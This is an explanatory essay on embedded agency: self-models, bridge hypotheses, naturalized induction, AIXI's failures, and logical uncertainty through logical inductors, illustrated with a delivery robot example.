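In a discussion of embedded agents, one participant asked why the agent couldn't use a low-resolution simulation of its own behaviour, an "Approximate Self", in its predictions. People seem to do something similar. When we imagine how a conversation will go, we think of what a reasonable person might say rather than simulating our own neurons.

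An approximate self-model avoids the problem of size because it can contain a smaller copy of itself, while an exact one would have to contain a copy as large as itself. If the self-model takes up a tenth of the robot's 8 gigabytes, its own self-model can take up a tenth of that, and so on, until the tenth model is smaller than one byte. Each model sits inside the one before it, so together they need only the original 800 megabytes.

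The proposal sensibly describes what a bounded agent should build, but it doesn't answer the harder question of how far the agent should trust the results of its approximate self-model. A model of a reasonable person leaves out a person's quirks, and the robot's 40 per cent rule leaves out urgency. A commenter in the discussion pointed out that the agent would have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, so it would still face logical uncertainty.

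In a separate discussion, another participant proposed a self-model that is complete but never fully worked out. The model would contain a compact description of itself, like a quine (a program that prints its own text), and the agent would expand only the parts it needed for a particular question. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. For example, a program can define the list of all whole numbers in one line and run without trouble, as long as it uses only the first ten.

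Suppose the robot wants to know whether its noon decision depends on which lift is working. It can examine the few hundred lines of code in the decision routine and the routines it calls, and find that none of them uses the lift's status, which gives it an exact answer. If it asks whether it will deliver at noon, it has to work out the conditions at noon, which depend on everything it does before then, and the expansion becomes too large. If it asks what answer it is about to give to this very question, it may have to keep expanding the same question and never finish.

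Someone asked why an agent needed to model its own insides instead of treating itself as a black box. The participant who proposed the model replied that the agent would still need to know which inputs lead to which outputs, and would also want to learn from evidence about its insides. A person who saw a scan of their own brain shouldn't have to ignore it because their model had no place for it. The robot could likewise use a report of a faulty memory chip to work out which of its decisions might be affected.

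So the on-demand model lets an agent store a complete description of its program and get exact answers to questions that involve only a small part of it, but it doesn't shorten long computations. If the robot started from its physical circuits without a memory map, it wouldn't know which part to expand to find a belief. The participant who proposed the model suspected that an agent could efficiently answer a whole class of questions about its best course of action, but didn't know how to design a method that would always finish with a correct answer.

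The two proposals could work together. The robot could expand the complete model until it reached a time limit, then use the approximate self to fill in whatever was missing. It would always get an answer, but the answer would be only as reliable as the approximations it used.

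## How does an agent tell which part of a physical model is itself?

When the robot looked up its battery charge in its memory, it assumed it knew which memory was its own. Suppose the building has two robots of the same make running the same program, one in bay 3 and one in bay 7. A complete and accurate simulation shows that at noon tomorrow the robot from bay 3 will be facing the charger's green light, and the robot from bay 7 will be facing a lift door. Neither robot can use the simulation to tell what it will see at noon unless it also knows which robot it is. Labelling the simulated robots "3" and "7" wouldn't help a robot that doesn't know its own number.

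To get from physics to an expectation, an agent needs three things. It needs data in its own internal format, such as a camera image or a battery reading of 62 per cent. It needs a hypothesis about the physical world. And it needs a bridge hypothesis, which links the physical description to the agent's own observations and actions. If $T^n(x)$ is the state of the world at noon, the agent will observe

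$$o = b(T^n(x)),$$

where *b* is the bridge. The function *h* from earlier gives the higher-level facts about everything in the building, including what each robot sees. The bridge picks out what this robot sees.

### Choosing a bridge

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes an imaginary agent called Cai, whose only experience is a stream of colours. Cai supposes that it is a tile in a grid of black, white and grey tiles that change according to fixed laws, and that it senses the four tiles next to it. One possible bridge between its colours and the tiles pairs cyan with black, yellow with white and magenta with grey, and matches each group of four colours to the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order. If Cai sees cyan, yellow, yellow and magenta, it concludes that the tile to the south is black, those to the west and north are white, and the one to the east is grey.

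A more complicated bridge could fit the colours Cai has seen to a world with simpler laws, and the two theories might predict different colours in future. So Cai has to judge the physics and the bridge together. If it penalised only complicated physics, it could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some elaborate experience. If it penalised only complicated bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects just like its own experiences.

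One natural compromise is to add the length of the physics to the length of the bridge and apply the Solomonoff prior to the total. Suppose one theory needs 500 bits for its physics and 20 for its bridge, and a rival needs 480 and 60. The totals are 520 and 540, so the first theory gets about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much weight, even though its physics is more complicated.

Most of the bridge may be simple for a robot that can examine its own circuits. Once it has found the right memory cell, it may only have to work out whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0, which it can test by storing a 1 and measuring the voltage. The memory map its engineers supplied is a set of bridge hypotheses of this kind.

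If the engineers instead programmed the robot to accept the map without question, it could misread its own beliefs after a hardware change. Suppose a technician installs a memory board on which high voltages stand for 0. In seven binary digits, 35 is 0100011, and reversing every digit gives 1011100, which is 92. A robot that inspected its own voltages would conclude that it believes its battery is 92 per cent full, when it believes the battery is 35 per cent full. The robot therefore needs to be able to revise the bridge as well as the physics, and it should trust a physical self-model no more than it trusts the bridge that connects the model to it.

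### The falling anvil

Naturalized induction is Bensinger's name for the problem of designing a reasoner that treats its own thinking as a physical process. Dualistic agents such as AIXI don't treat their thinking this way. Bensinger calls them Cartesian and pictures one as a computer, Alice, that can only exchange bits with a second computer, Everett, which represents the rest of the world.

Alice can learn from the bits she receives. Suppose she starts with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, copies her last bit, or reverses it. If she sends a 1 and receives a 1, only "always 1" and "copies" remain, each with a probability of 50 per cent. But she has no hypothesis in which Everett erases her memory or smashes her, because she can only form hypotheses about which bit comes next.

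Suppose an anvil is about to fall on Cai. If all of Cai's hypotheses are about which colours it will see, it will expect to keep seeing colours after the anvil lands. If its bridge connects seeing colours to the tiles that make up its sensor, it can predict that the colours will stop when the anvil destroys those tiles. Bensinger treats the failure to predict this as a separate fault from Cartesianism, because a dualist could believe that its experiences will end. AIXI has both faults.

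Cai doesn't need a complete self-model to avoid the anvil. Suppose it knows only that it has a sensor on its left and a motor on its right, and that it wants as many grey tiles as possible. It can work out that without the sensor it would act on beliefs that no longer match the world, and there would be fewer grey tiles. So it will protect the sensor without instruction, whereas a Cartesian agent would protect it only if the programmers had anticipated that danger.

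One reader objected that an ordinary agent can represent its own destruction as a state of the world in which it can never earn reward again. Bensinger agreed, but doubted that anyone could automate such fixes or find one that covers every case. An agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions its computations depend on, not just what would kill it.

The reader then questioned whether the distinction between Cartesian and naturalized agents is fundamental. If a self-model helps an agent predict its observations and achieve its goals, a sufficiently intelligent learner will acquire one, as long as it doesn't destroy itself first. People start out as intuitive dualists but learn from experience that drugs and head injuries affect how they think. On this view, the anvil illustrates the more general problem that no agent can learn by trial and error from a mistake it doesn't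 survive.

Bensinger's follow-up, *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips but would remain certain that damage to its body can't corrupt its memories. A reader commented that if naturalized induction is a computer program, AIXI must already be considering it, because AIXI considers every program.

Both seem partly right. One of the programs AIXI considers could simulate a building containing a robot's memory board, but AIXI would still treat its own policy as fixed.

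Suppose a shortcut through the boiler room gives the robot time for one extra delivery, but the heat has a 20 per cent chance of corrupting its memory. With a corrupted memory, it would make bad decisions all week and lose 30 deliveries. The expected change is

$$1 - 0.2\times30 = -5 \text{ deliveries}.$$

If the robot plans as AIXI does, it expects to gain one delivery, because it assumes it will keep making good decisions. It could learn an equivalent of the right answer, such as a rule that its wheels sometimes stop responding to commands after a visit to the boiler room. But it would need evidence for that rule, and *The Problem with AIXI* points out that punishing an agent is no use once it has dropped an anvil on itself. A physical self-model is therefore most valuable for dangers the agent has not already met in a milder form, since an ordinary learner could learn to avoid the rest.

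Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have since proposed a formal theory of naturalized induction, which Kosoy explains in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

### When a correct model makes choices seem pointless

An agent that finds itself in its physical model can instead come to doubt that its decisions affect anything. Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that this would probably happen to a computer running an approximate version of AIXI. To set the anvil problem aside, Christiano puts the computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for incoming signals and another for outgoing ones. The agent can infer the laws and initial state of its universe, both of which have short descriptions. Specifying which signals are on the two wires then takes another 10,000 bits.

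The agent now has two explanations of what it observes. In Model 1, its choices control the outgoing wire and physical law controls everything else. In Model 2, physical law controls everything, including the outgoing wire, and the agent's choices have no effect. Both models make perfect predictions, because the computer really does send whatever the agent chooses. But Model 2 is about 10,000 bits shorter, since it doesn't have to specify where the choices enter the world, so it gets about 2<sup>10,000</sup> times as much weight.

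Under Model 2, every action leads to the same expected reward, so it has no influence on what the agent does. Many strange models are also much shorter than Model 1, so they outweigh it and keep the agent from behaving sensibly. Christiano's deliberately silly example, Model 3, is the same as Model 2 except that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs a particular string of 19 bits. If describing this exception takes 100 bits, Model 3 has 2<sup>9,900</sup> times the weight of Model 1. The agent will try the string, receive nothing, and move on to a model with a different string. Its real behaviour would depend on a huge number of such models, but it would probably be just as arbitrary.

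One reader suggested that the strange models would cancel out, because for every model in which some string leads to a reward, there is an equally complex one in which it leads to a penalty. Christiano had already called complete cancellation "outlandishly unlikely". Even if the two descriptions differ in length by only one bit, one model has twice the weight of the other, and the difference in weight is still almost 3,000 orders of magnitude larger than the weight of Model 1.

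Another reader pointed out that AIXI's formula takes the agent's actions as given and penalises only the complexity of what produces its observations. The argument might therefore apply mainly to versions of AIXI that also predict their own actions. Wyeth and Hutter used such a version in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* when they set out to prove that AIXI fails in the ways its critics allege. But Christiano's reasoning doesn't seem to depend on this difference, because a physical simulation of the universe already includes the computer in the box and so generates the agent's outputs without any addition to the program.

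A bounded agent might escape the problem because it knows less. It can't simulate its entire universe, so it can compare only a few of the outgoing signals with Model 2, while it can easily check nearly all of them against Model 1. If it assumes that Model 2 has a 50% chance of being right about each bit it hasn't checked, Model 2 loses its advantage after 10,000 unchecked bits.

Christiano doesn't expect this to protect the agent for long. A sensible reasoner gives some fixed probability to a simple theory being exactly right, even if the reasoner can't work out all the theory's consequences, as people do with physics. The agent may also be able to watch the circuits that produce its outgoing signals, or know that an algorithm produces them. Either would push it back towards Model 2. The robot, which has its own circuit diagram, would therefore be at greater risk than one that knew nothing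 about its hardware. Its self-model would be true and its predictions accurate, but acting on them wouldn't be safe.

The mistake seems to be treating the agent's choice and the computer's output as two separate things. An agent needs a bridge for its actions as well as its observations, so that it can recognise its choice as an event in that computer. Model 2 would then imply that a different choice would have meant a different signal on the wire. But AIXI selects models for how well they predict and how short they are, so it has no reason to adopt this bridge, which makes the model longer without improving its predictions.

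### Starting from what an agent can refute

Jessica Taylor, who made the argument from encrypted minds, has a different way to preserve choice. She treats agents that receive observations and choose actions as basic, and she defines physical laws by what such agents could refute.

For the robot, "I will deliver at noon" can't be a law, because the robot can refute it by recharging instead. The same is true of "I will do whatever this procedure recommends", if the robot can run the procedure first and then do something else. But "If I press the lift button, the light will come on" could be a law. The robot can test that statement by pressing the button, but can't make it false just by deciding to.

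Cause and effect therefore depend on what the agent can do. An agent that can't strike a match can't refute the claim that striking it would light it. Even the law of gravity becomes a claim about a particular arrangement, in which the robot chooses a height, drops an object and reads a camera's record of the fall. If the robot drops a parcel from 1,000 millimetres, the parcel should be about 951 millimetres from the floor a tenth of a second later. If the record shows 900, the law is false for this arrangement. The robot can test the law only at heights it can choose and to the camera's precision, so the law it can refute is narrower than the textbook law.

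The agent can apply the same method to itself. Let C be a computer with a camera and a motor, which keeps a complete log of its states, inputs and outputs. The agent can check the log to see whether C follows a particular program, at least for the states that C actually reaches. It can then consider the hypothesis "I effectively run on computer C". This is false if there is some way the agent could behave that would lead to either of these results:

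- At some time, the agent observes one thing and C registers another.
- At some time, the agent takes one action and C takes another.

The robot can use this test to find out which bay it is in. It switches its lamp on or off at random ten times and then reads both robots' logs. If the log from bay 7 differs even once from what the robot did, the robot doesn't run on that computer. If the log from bay 3 matches all ten times, the chance of that happening by coincidence is 1 in 1,024.

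Taylor includes the word "effectively" because running on a computer may require more than passing the test. An agent can also effectively run on several computers at once, such as two identical machines that always receive the same inputs. A backup computer that received the robot's camera feed and repeated its commands would also pass the lamp test, but the hypothesis has to hold for every way the robot could behave, including unplugging the backup. If the robot still saw the corridor while the backup registered nothing, it would know that it doesn't run on the backup.

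The robot could try the same thing with its own computer, but if the hypothesis were true, it wouldn't be around to record the result, which is the anvil problem again. Taylor's test can give the robot good evidence about where its observations and actions take place, but it has to infer what would end them from other evidence, such as what happens to other robots.

On Taylor's account, the agent needn't conclude from physics that its choices have no effect. If it runs on C, its action and C's action are always the same, and it can't find out what C will do in time to do the opposite. She also considers whether this gives every event two competing causes. Suppose that at eleven o'clock the robot builds a circuit that will override its noon output. Its decision at eleven then determines what happens at noon, and its decision at noon has no influence. If it doesn't build the circuit, its decision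 at noon determines what happens. The agent and the computer aren't competing causes in either case.

She contrasts this with the view of Gary Drescher, who starts from physics and asks which physical systems make choices. Drescher accepts that everything a machine will do is "inalterably determined" once it starts running. But the machine may still act for the sake of a goal, and we can ask whether it achieved that goal and whether another action would have served the goal better. Drescher calls such a system a choice machine. The robot would qualify, because it recharges in order to finish its deliveries and relies on claims about what would happen if it did or didn't recharge.

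Drescher and Taylor would expect the same results from scientific experiments, but they disagree about whether the future is already settled from the agent's own point of view. Taylor denies that it is. Drescher holds that an agent can accept the physical self-model as the basic account of what it is and still regard itself as choosing. Taylor treats the self-model as a conjecture, which the agent has reason to trust because it has tried to refute it and failed.

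Taylor's approach is probably more useful to the robot, because it gives the robot something to check. But she says she hasn't shown that her account is free of paradoxes. Her account also describes a single agent, and still needs a definition of what it means for other agents to exist. Drescher's starting point makes this easier, because a physical world can contain any number of choice machines.

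### When physics may not say what to expect

On both of these views, physics predicts an agent's observations once the agent has located itself in the world. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller (2026) argues that physics can't always do this. In Müller's example, a dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate them after death. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being here now, that there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that there is nothing else to know. Asking the simulated person wouldn't settle the question, because they would remember falling asleep in hospital and report having woken up either way.

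Suppose the robot learns that engineers will copy its memory into two new bodies tonight, one in the north wing and one in the south, and scrap the original. Its physical model predicts what each copy will see at noon, but not which view the robot should expect. The lamp test can't help, because tonight there is only one robot. Müller points out that a rule for dividing probability among copies, such as the seemingly natural 50 per cent each, is an addition to physics.

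Cosmologists face a similar question about Boltzmann brains, which are chance arrangements of matter that work like human brains and have false memories of a normal life. Some models of the universe might predict 10<sup>100</sup> times as many of them as ordinary brains. A cosmologist who concludes that we are probably Boltzmann brains in such a universe is also assuming that we should set our expectations by counting brains, and that assumption isn't part of the physics.

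The doctor thinks "Which one will I be?" has no answer beyond the physical facts. Müller proposes that it always has an objective answer, at least a probabilistic one, that doesn't depend on the agent's place in a world. His theory describes an agent at a given moment as a pattern of information, or self state. A universal method of induction, applied to that pattern alone, gives the probability of each possible next state. In the simplest version, the self state is a string of bits *x* that grows one bit at a time. The probability that the next bit is *b* is **M**(*b*|*x*), the probability that the Solomonoff prior gives to *b* after *x*.

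This might seem to leave no room for ordinary physics, but two theorems connect them. If some computable process μ generates the bits, then with probability 1

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\left|\mathbf{M}(b\,|\,x_1\ldots x_n)-\mu(b\,|\,x_1\ldots x_n)\right| = 0.$$

So if the laws of physics are computable, Müller's probabilities and those of physics will agree in the long run. The other theorem assumes that the bits follow **M**. For any computable process μ, the probability that they will come to behave as if μ were generating them is then at least 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, where *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. This minimum is about one in a million if the shortest program is 20 bits long, and about one in a trillion if it is 40 bits long. Agents should therefore tend to find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple laws. Müller also concludes that we should never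 expect to have the experiences of a Boltzmann brain, however many such brains there are, because induction favours the continuation of the regularities already in our memories.

Müller accepts that the physical state of a person's brain fully explains their experiences throughout their life. On this view, the robot can trust its physical self-model during its normal working life, but not when engineers copy it, move it into a simulation or scrap it. The argument for those cases relies on extending a method that works in ordinary life, since only the agent could check the predictions. The theory is also unfinished, because in its simplest version an agent only accumulates bits and can never forget anything. Even if Müller is right, **M** is uncomputable, so the robot couldn't calculate whether to expect the north wing or the south.

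## What should an agent believe when it knows its physics but cannot compute the consequences?

Suppose the robot knows which computer it runs on, and has the right physics, the right program and a reliable bridge. It still can't tell the customer what it will do at noon, because it hasn't had time to work that out. It could offer a probability instead, but standard probability theory doesn't cover a reasoner that is unsure only because it hasn't finished a calculation.

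### Believing everything that follows

Wolpert illustrates the problem with prime numbers. In a common mathematical treatment of knowledge, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible world that the agent hasn't ruled out. Suppose someone multiplies two huge primes and honestly tells the agent the product. Only one pair of primes gives that product, so the pair is the same in every world the agent considers possible. The agent therefore counts as knowing both primes, even if it has no way to find them. This treatment assumes that an agent knows everything its knowledge implies, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Wolpert avoids the assumption by basing knowledge on inference devices, which must be able to answer questions about what they know.

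Probability theory makes the same assumption. If A implies B, the probability of B can't be lower than the probability of A. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the Bayesian must give it a probability of zero. Most people who hadn't looked up the digit would say 10 per cent, which the theory forbids.

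Standard Bayesian reasoning does not allow logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts the agent already knows. For example, a Bayesian robot could be unsure how full its battery will be at noon, but not what its program does with a given charge.

The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated more can make a Dutch book against almost anyone. Suppose the robot will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays one euro if its program chooses the charger on a particular list of inputs. An engineer who has already run the program on those inputs can't lose. By this standard, the robot is irrational just because it hasn't finished a computation.

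### Testing a self-model that makes no known predictions

Logical omniscience also matters when an agent tests its self-model. Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses by how probable each made the evidence *e*:

$$\frac{P(H_1\,|\,e)}{P(H_2\,|\,e)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(e\,|\,H_1)}{P(e\,|\,H_2)}.$$

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the engineers installed version 1 or version 2 of its program, and that it went to the charger at noon yesterday. In those conditions version 1 would have recharged and version 2 would have delivered, so the robot has conclusive evidence for version 1. But if it hasn't run either version on those conditions, it doesn't know this and gives each a 50 per cent chance of recharging. The last fraction then equals 1, and the robot learns nothing about which version it has. Demski and Garrabrant, in their discussion at MIRI, compare this to weighing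 something without knowing which side of the scales the weights belong on.

Treating an uncomputed prediction as a coin toss can lead the robot to reject a true model. Over 20 days, its rule about recharging below 40 per cent made each prediction with 95 per cent confidence and was right 19 times. The rule therefore gave that record a probability of 0.95<sup>19</sup> × 0.05, or about 0.019. If the robot assigns 50 per cent to every decision under the transistor-level model, the same record gets a probability of 0.5<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million. By Bayes' rule, this record then favours the false rule over the true physics by a factor of about 20,000.

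It is a mistake to treat the robot's inability to compute with the transistor model as evidence against the model. If the model is true, the log of past noons is good evidence about what it implies, so the robot should expect the model to agree with the rule about 95 per cent of the time. The log then gives the robot no reason to prefer either the model or the rule. But to reason this way, the robot must be able to assign sensible probabilities to consequences of the model that it cannot compute.

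The robot also needs a way to use old observations. Suppose that next week it finishes running version 1 on yesterday's conditions, and the result, "recharge", matches what it observed yesterday. That should count in favour of version 1, although the robot has made no new observation. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but his explanation still counted as strong evidence for general relativity. A perfect Bayesian would have drawn every conclusion from the orbit as soon as the measurements came in.

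### Why learning theorems can make beliefs swing

An obvious repair is to start with probabilities that a computer can calculate, and then to treat each newly proved fact as an observation. Let A be the claim that the robot's program will choose the charger, and suppose the robot gives it 50 per cent. Let B and C be two unrelated mathematical claims that happen to be true, though the robot gives each only 10 per cent. Its theorem prover first reports "A or B". This rules out the case in which both are false, so the probability of A rises to

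$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.1}\approx0.91.$$

Next the prover reports "not-A or C", and the same kind of calculation brings the probability of A back to 50 per cent. Both reports are true whether or not the robot recharges, because B and C are true. The robot has learned nothing useful about its decision, but its confidence in A has gone from 50 per cent to 91 and back. The prover can repeat this with another pair of surprising truths.

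The swings would have to stop if the robot had initially given the complete truth about arithmetic a positive probability. Each full swing reduces the probability of everything proved so far by a factor of ten, so if the truth began with a probability of one in a million, there could be at most six swings. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. The robot's starting probabilities therefore include no correct hypothesis, and nothing guarantees that its beliefs will settle. Garrabrant and colleagues find the same problem in a Solomonoff prior conditioned on more axioms of arithmetic each day. The probability it gives to the growing list of axioms shrinks to zero, so its conditional probabilities may not be well behaved.

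*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how much one would have to give up to avoid this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted probabilities that covered a language rich enough to express science and that a machine could use. A natural further requirement is that the probability that some number has a property should be the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has it. The paper shows that any coherent probabilities over arithmetic that meet this requirement assign 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them.

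If the probabilities only have to respect what is provable, a program can produce a series of estimates that converge on them, but no one ever knows how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues conclude that this is the best their approach can do, and that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". A reasoner that wants usable probabilities now has to accept some inconsistency in them.

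### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues accept the inconsistency and limit how much anyone can profit from it. They treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the robot gives "my program returns 'recharge' on these inputs" a probability of 0.7, it will buy or sell that share for 70 cents.

Calculation proceeds in stages called days. A theorem prover, or "deductive process", adds to a list of proved sentences, and *D*<sub>*n*</sub> is the list on day *n*. A trader is a program that produces an order for each day, such as "buy three shares of this and sell two of that". The sizes of its orders may depend on prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in the order. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write its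 order for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Unproved sentences haven't paid out yet, so valuing a trader's shares takes some care. A plausible world on day *n* is any way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with *D*<sub>*n*</sub>. Let *W* be such a world, and let *W*(*T*<sub>1</sub> + … + *T*<sub>*n*</sub>) be what the trader's cash and shares would be worth in it. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

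$$\{\,W(T_1+\ldots+T_n)\;:\;n\geq1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover will eventually prove "X or Y" but will never settle X or Y separately. A trader buys ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents, for 5 euros in total. Once "X or Y" is proved, the shares are worth at least 10 euros in every plausible world. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor must eventually correct them.

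### Pricing the last digit of a long computation

Suppose the robot starts a long computation every day and wants to predict the last digit of each result well before it is ready. There are ten shares, one for each digit, and the share for the correct digit will pay one euro. At first the share for 7 costs 20 cents and the others cost 10 cents each, so all ten together cost 1.10 euros. A trader can sell one of each, owe one euro, and keep 10 cents whatever the digit is. The total therefore has to come down to one euro.

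The ten prices could add up to a euro with 7 at 19 cents and the other digits at 9 cents each. But if 7 comes up only one time in ten, a trader that sells it every day gains 9 cents a day on average, which pushes all ten prices towards 10 cents. Suppose instead that the prices are all 10 cents but every result so far has been even. A trader that notices this can buy all five even digits for 50 cents and collect a euro, long before anyone has proved that the pattern holds or finished the next computation.

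Each price must make the traders' orders cancel. Let *p* be the price of an even digit. Suppose the trader that values an even digit at 10 cents orders 100(0.10 − *p*) shares, where a negative number means selling, and the trader that has noticed the pattern orders 300(0.20 − *p*). Their orders cancel at 17.5 cents, where the first sells 7.5 shares to the second. By the same reasoning, odd digits cost 2.5 cents each. The first trader loses money on average every day until it reaches its limit, and the price of an even digit moves to 20 cents.

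The full algorithm does this with every possible efficient trader. They all appear in a list of all programs paired with all polynomial time limits, and the algorithm adds one more entry from this list each day. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget in any plausible world. It then adds the orders together, with a weight of 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup> for trader *k* with budget *b*, and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> on day *n*, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

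The combined trader's gains over all time therefore total at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or one unit of money. No single trader can exploit the market either. If one could, the combined trader would too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and the budgets limit what all the others can lose. The algorithm starts with no understanding of arithmetic. It needs only reports of the form "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", and it learns how the sentences are related from the traders that profit.

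### What a logical inductor learns about itself

The theorems concern infinite sequences of sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … that a program can write down quickly, even if checking them is slow. For example, φ<sub>*n*</sub> could be "the robot's program returns 'recharge' on the inputs for day *n*". ℙ<sub>*n*</sub>(φ) is the price of φ on day *n*, and *x*<sub>*n*</sub> ≈ *y*<sub>*n*</sub> means that the difference between them shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

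If every sentence in the sequence is provable, then ℙ<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) ≈ 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow planning routine always returns one of three routes, but nobody can prove this in general. For large enough *n*, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day *n* that the *n*th result will be one of the three, though the computation may not finish for years. If the sentences look random to every efficient method, but a proportion *p* of them are true, then ℙ<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) ≈ *p*. So a logical inductor can learn a summary of its own program without being able to run it, much as a physicist can learn the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule.

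The calibration theorem applies to sequences in which each sentence is provable or disprovable. Suppose ℙ<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) lies between *a* and *b* on infinitely many days. (The theorem gives only partial weight to days when the probability is very near the edge of this range.) If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, its limit lies between *a* and *b*. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning arbitrarily close to that range. So when the robot assigns a probability of 80 per cent to sentences about such decisions, about 80 per cent of them should be true in the long run, provided that proportion converges.

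A reasoner can give sensible probabilities and still have a bad track record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false. A reasoner who can't predict the clusters should give each sentence 50 per cent, but in the middle of a huge true cluster its record will look terrible. Feedback helps because, if an efficient method can find out each answer before the next forecast is due, the average error in the prices shrinks to zero, even on subsets of days that an efficient method picks out. The robot's noon decisions roughly meet this condition, because the robot can run its decision routine on today's logged inputs before it predicts tomorrow's decision.

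Calibration could hold for a forecaster that knew nothing about itself. The introspection theorem is about sentences that describe the inductor's own prices. For suitable bounds *a*<sub>*n*</sub> and *b*<sub>*n*</sub>, and any efficiently computable margins δ<sub>*n*</sub> that shrink to zero, there are errors ε<sub>*n*</sub> that also shrink to zero, such that:

- If ℙ<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) lies between *a*<sub>*n*</sub> + δ<sub>*n*</sub> and *b*<sub>*n*</sub> − δ<sub>*n*</sub>, the price of "*a*<sub>*n*</sub> < ℙ<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) < *b*<sub>*n*</sub>" on day *n* is above 1 − ε<sub>*n*</sub>.
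- If ℙ<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) lies outside the range from *a*<sub>*n*</sub> − δ<sub>*n*</sub> to *b*<sub>*n*</sub> + δ<sub>*n*</sub>, that price is below ε<sub>*n*</sub>.

If the price of "recharge" is 62 cents, for example, a mature inductor will be almost certain that the price is between 60 and 70 cents. The sentences refer to its prices through the algorithm that computes them, so the inductor is right about what a formal description of itself implies. But that description already identifies the prices, as the robot's memory map identifies its battery estimate. The theorem doesn't help an agent find its beliefs in an unlabelled list of voltages.

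### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

A logical inductor also respects what it will think after more calculation. Let *f*(*n*) be some later day that an efficient method can work out, and let 𝔼<sub>*n*</sub> be the average value that the inductor expects on day *n*. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big).$$

The robot's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that more calculation will leave it 90 per cent sure of recharging, and a 75 per cent chance that it will end up only 10 per cent sure. Its probability now should be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30 per cent. It shouldn't settle on 60 per cent, because it would then expect more calculation to lower that figure on average.

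The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above *p*, it would give φ at least *p* now. To state this exactly, let 1(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) be 1 if φ<sub>*n*</sub> is true and 0 if it is false. Let *I*<sub>*n*</sub> be 0 if the later price ℙ<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) is at most *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, and let it rise steadily to 1 as that price climbs to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> + δ<sub>*n*</sub>. Then

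$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(1(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big)\gtrsim p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n(I_n),$$

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero. A robot that now thinks delivery unlikely would change its mind if it found out that, after another week of calculation, it would be 95 per cent sure of delivering. Löb's theorem prevents a formal proof system from trusting its own proofs to a comparable degree.

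However, this trust covers only the algorithm, not the machine that runs it, because ℙ<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub> is what the algorithm produces when it runs correctly. If heat from the boiler room corrupts the robot's memory, the theorem gives the robot no reason to trust the numbers it finds there next week. To judge whether those numbers are reliable, the robot would have to combine its logical beliefs with physical evidence about its memory board. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the market's sentences could be about data such as the pixels of a webcam, so that one inductor learns about both logic and the physical world, but they leave the details for later work.

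### A sentence about its own price

Self-reference could still cause trouble. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders can make a large profit by buying it. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and they can make a large profit by selling it. This is a market version of the liar paradox, and of the box that always flashes the light nobody predicted.

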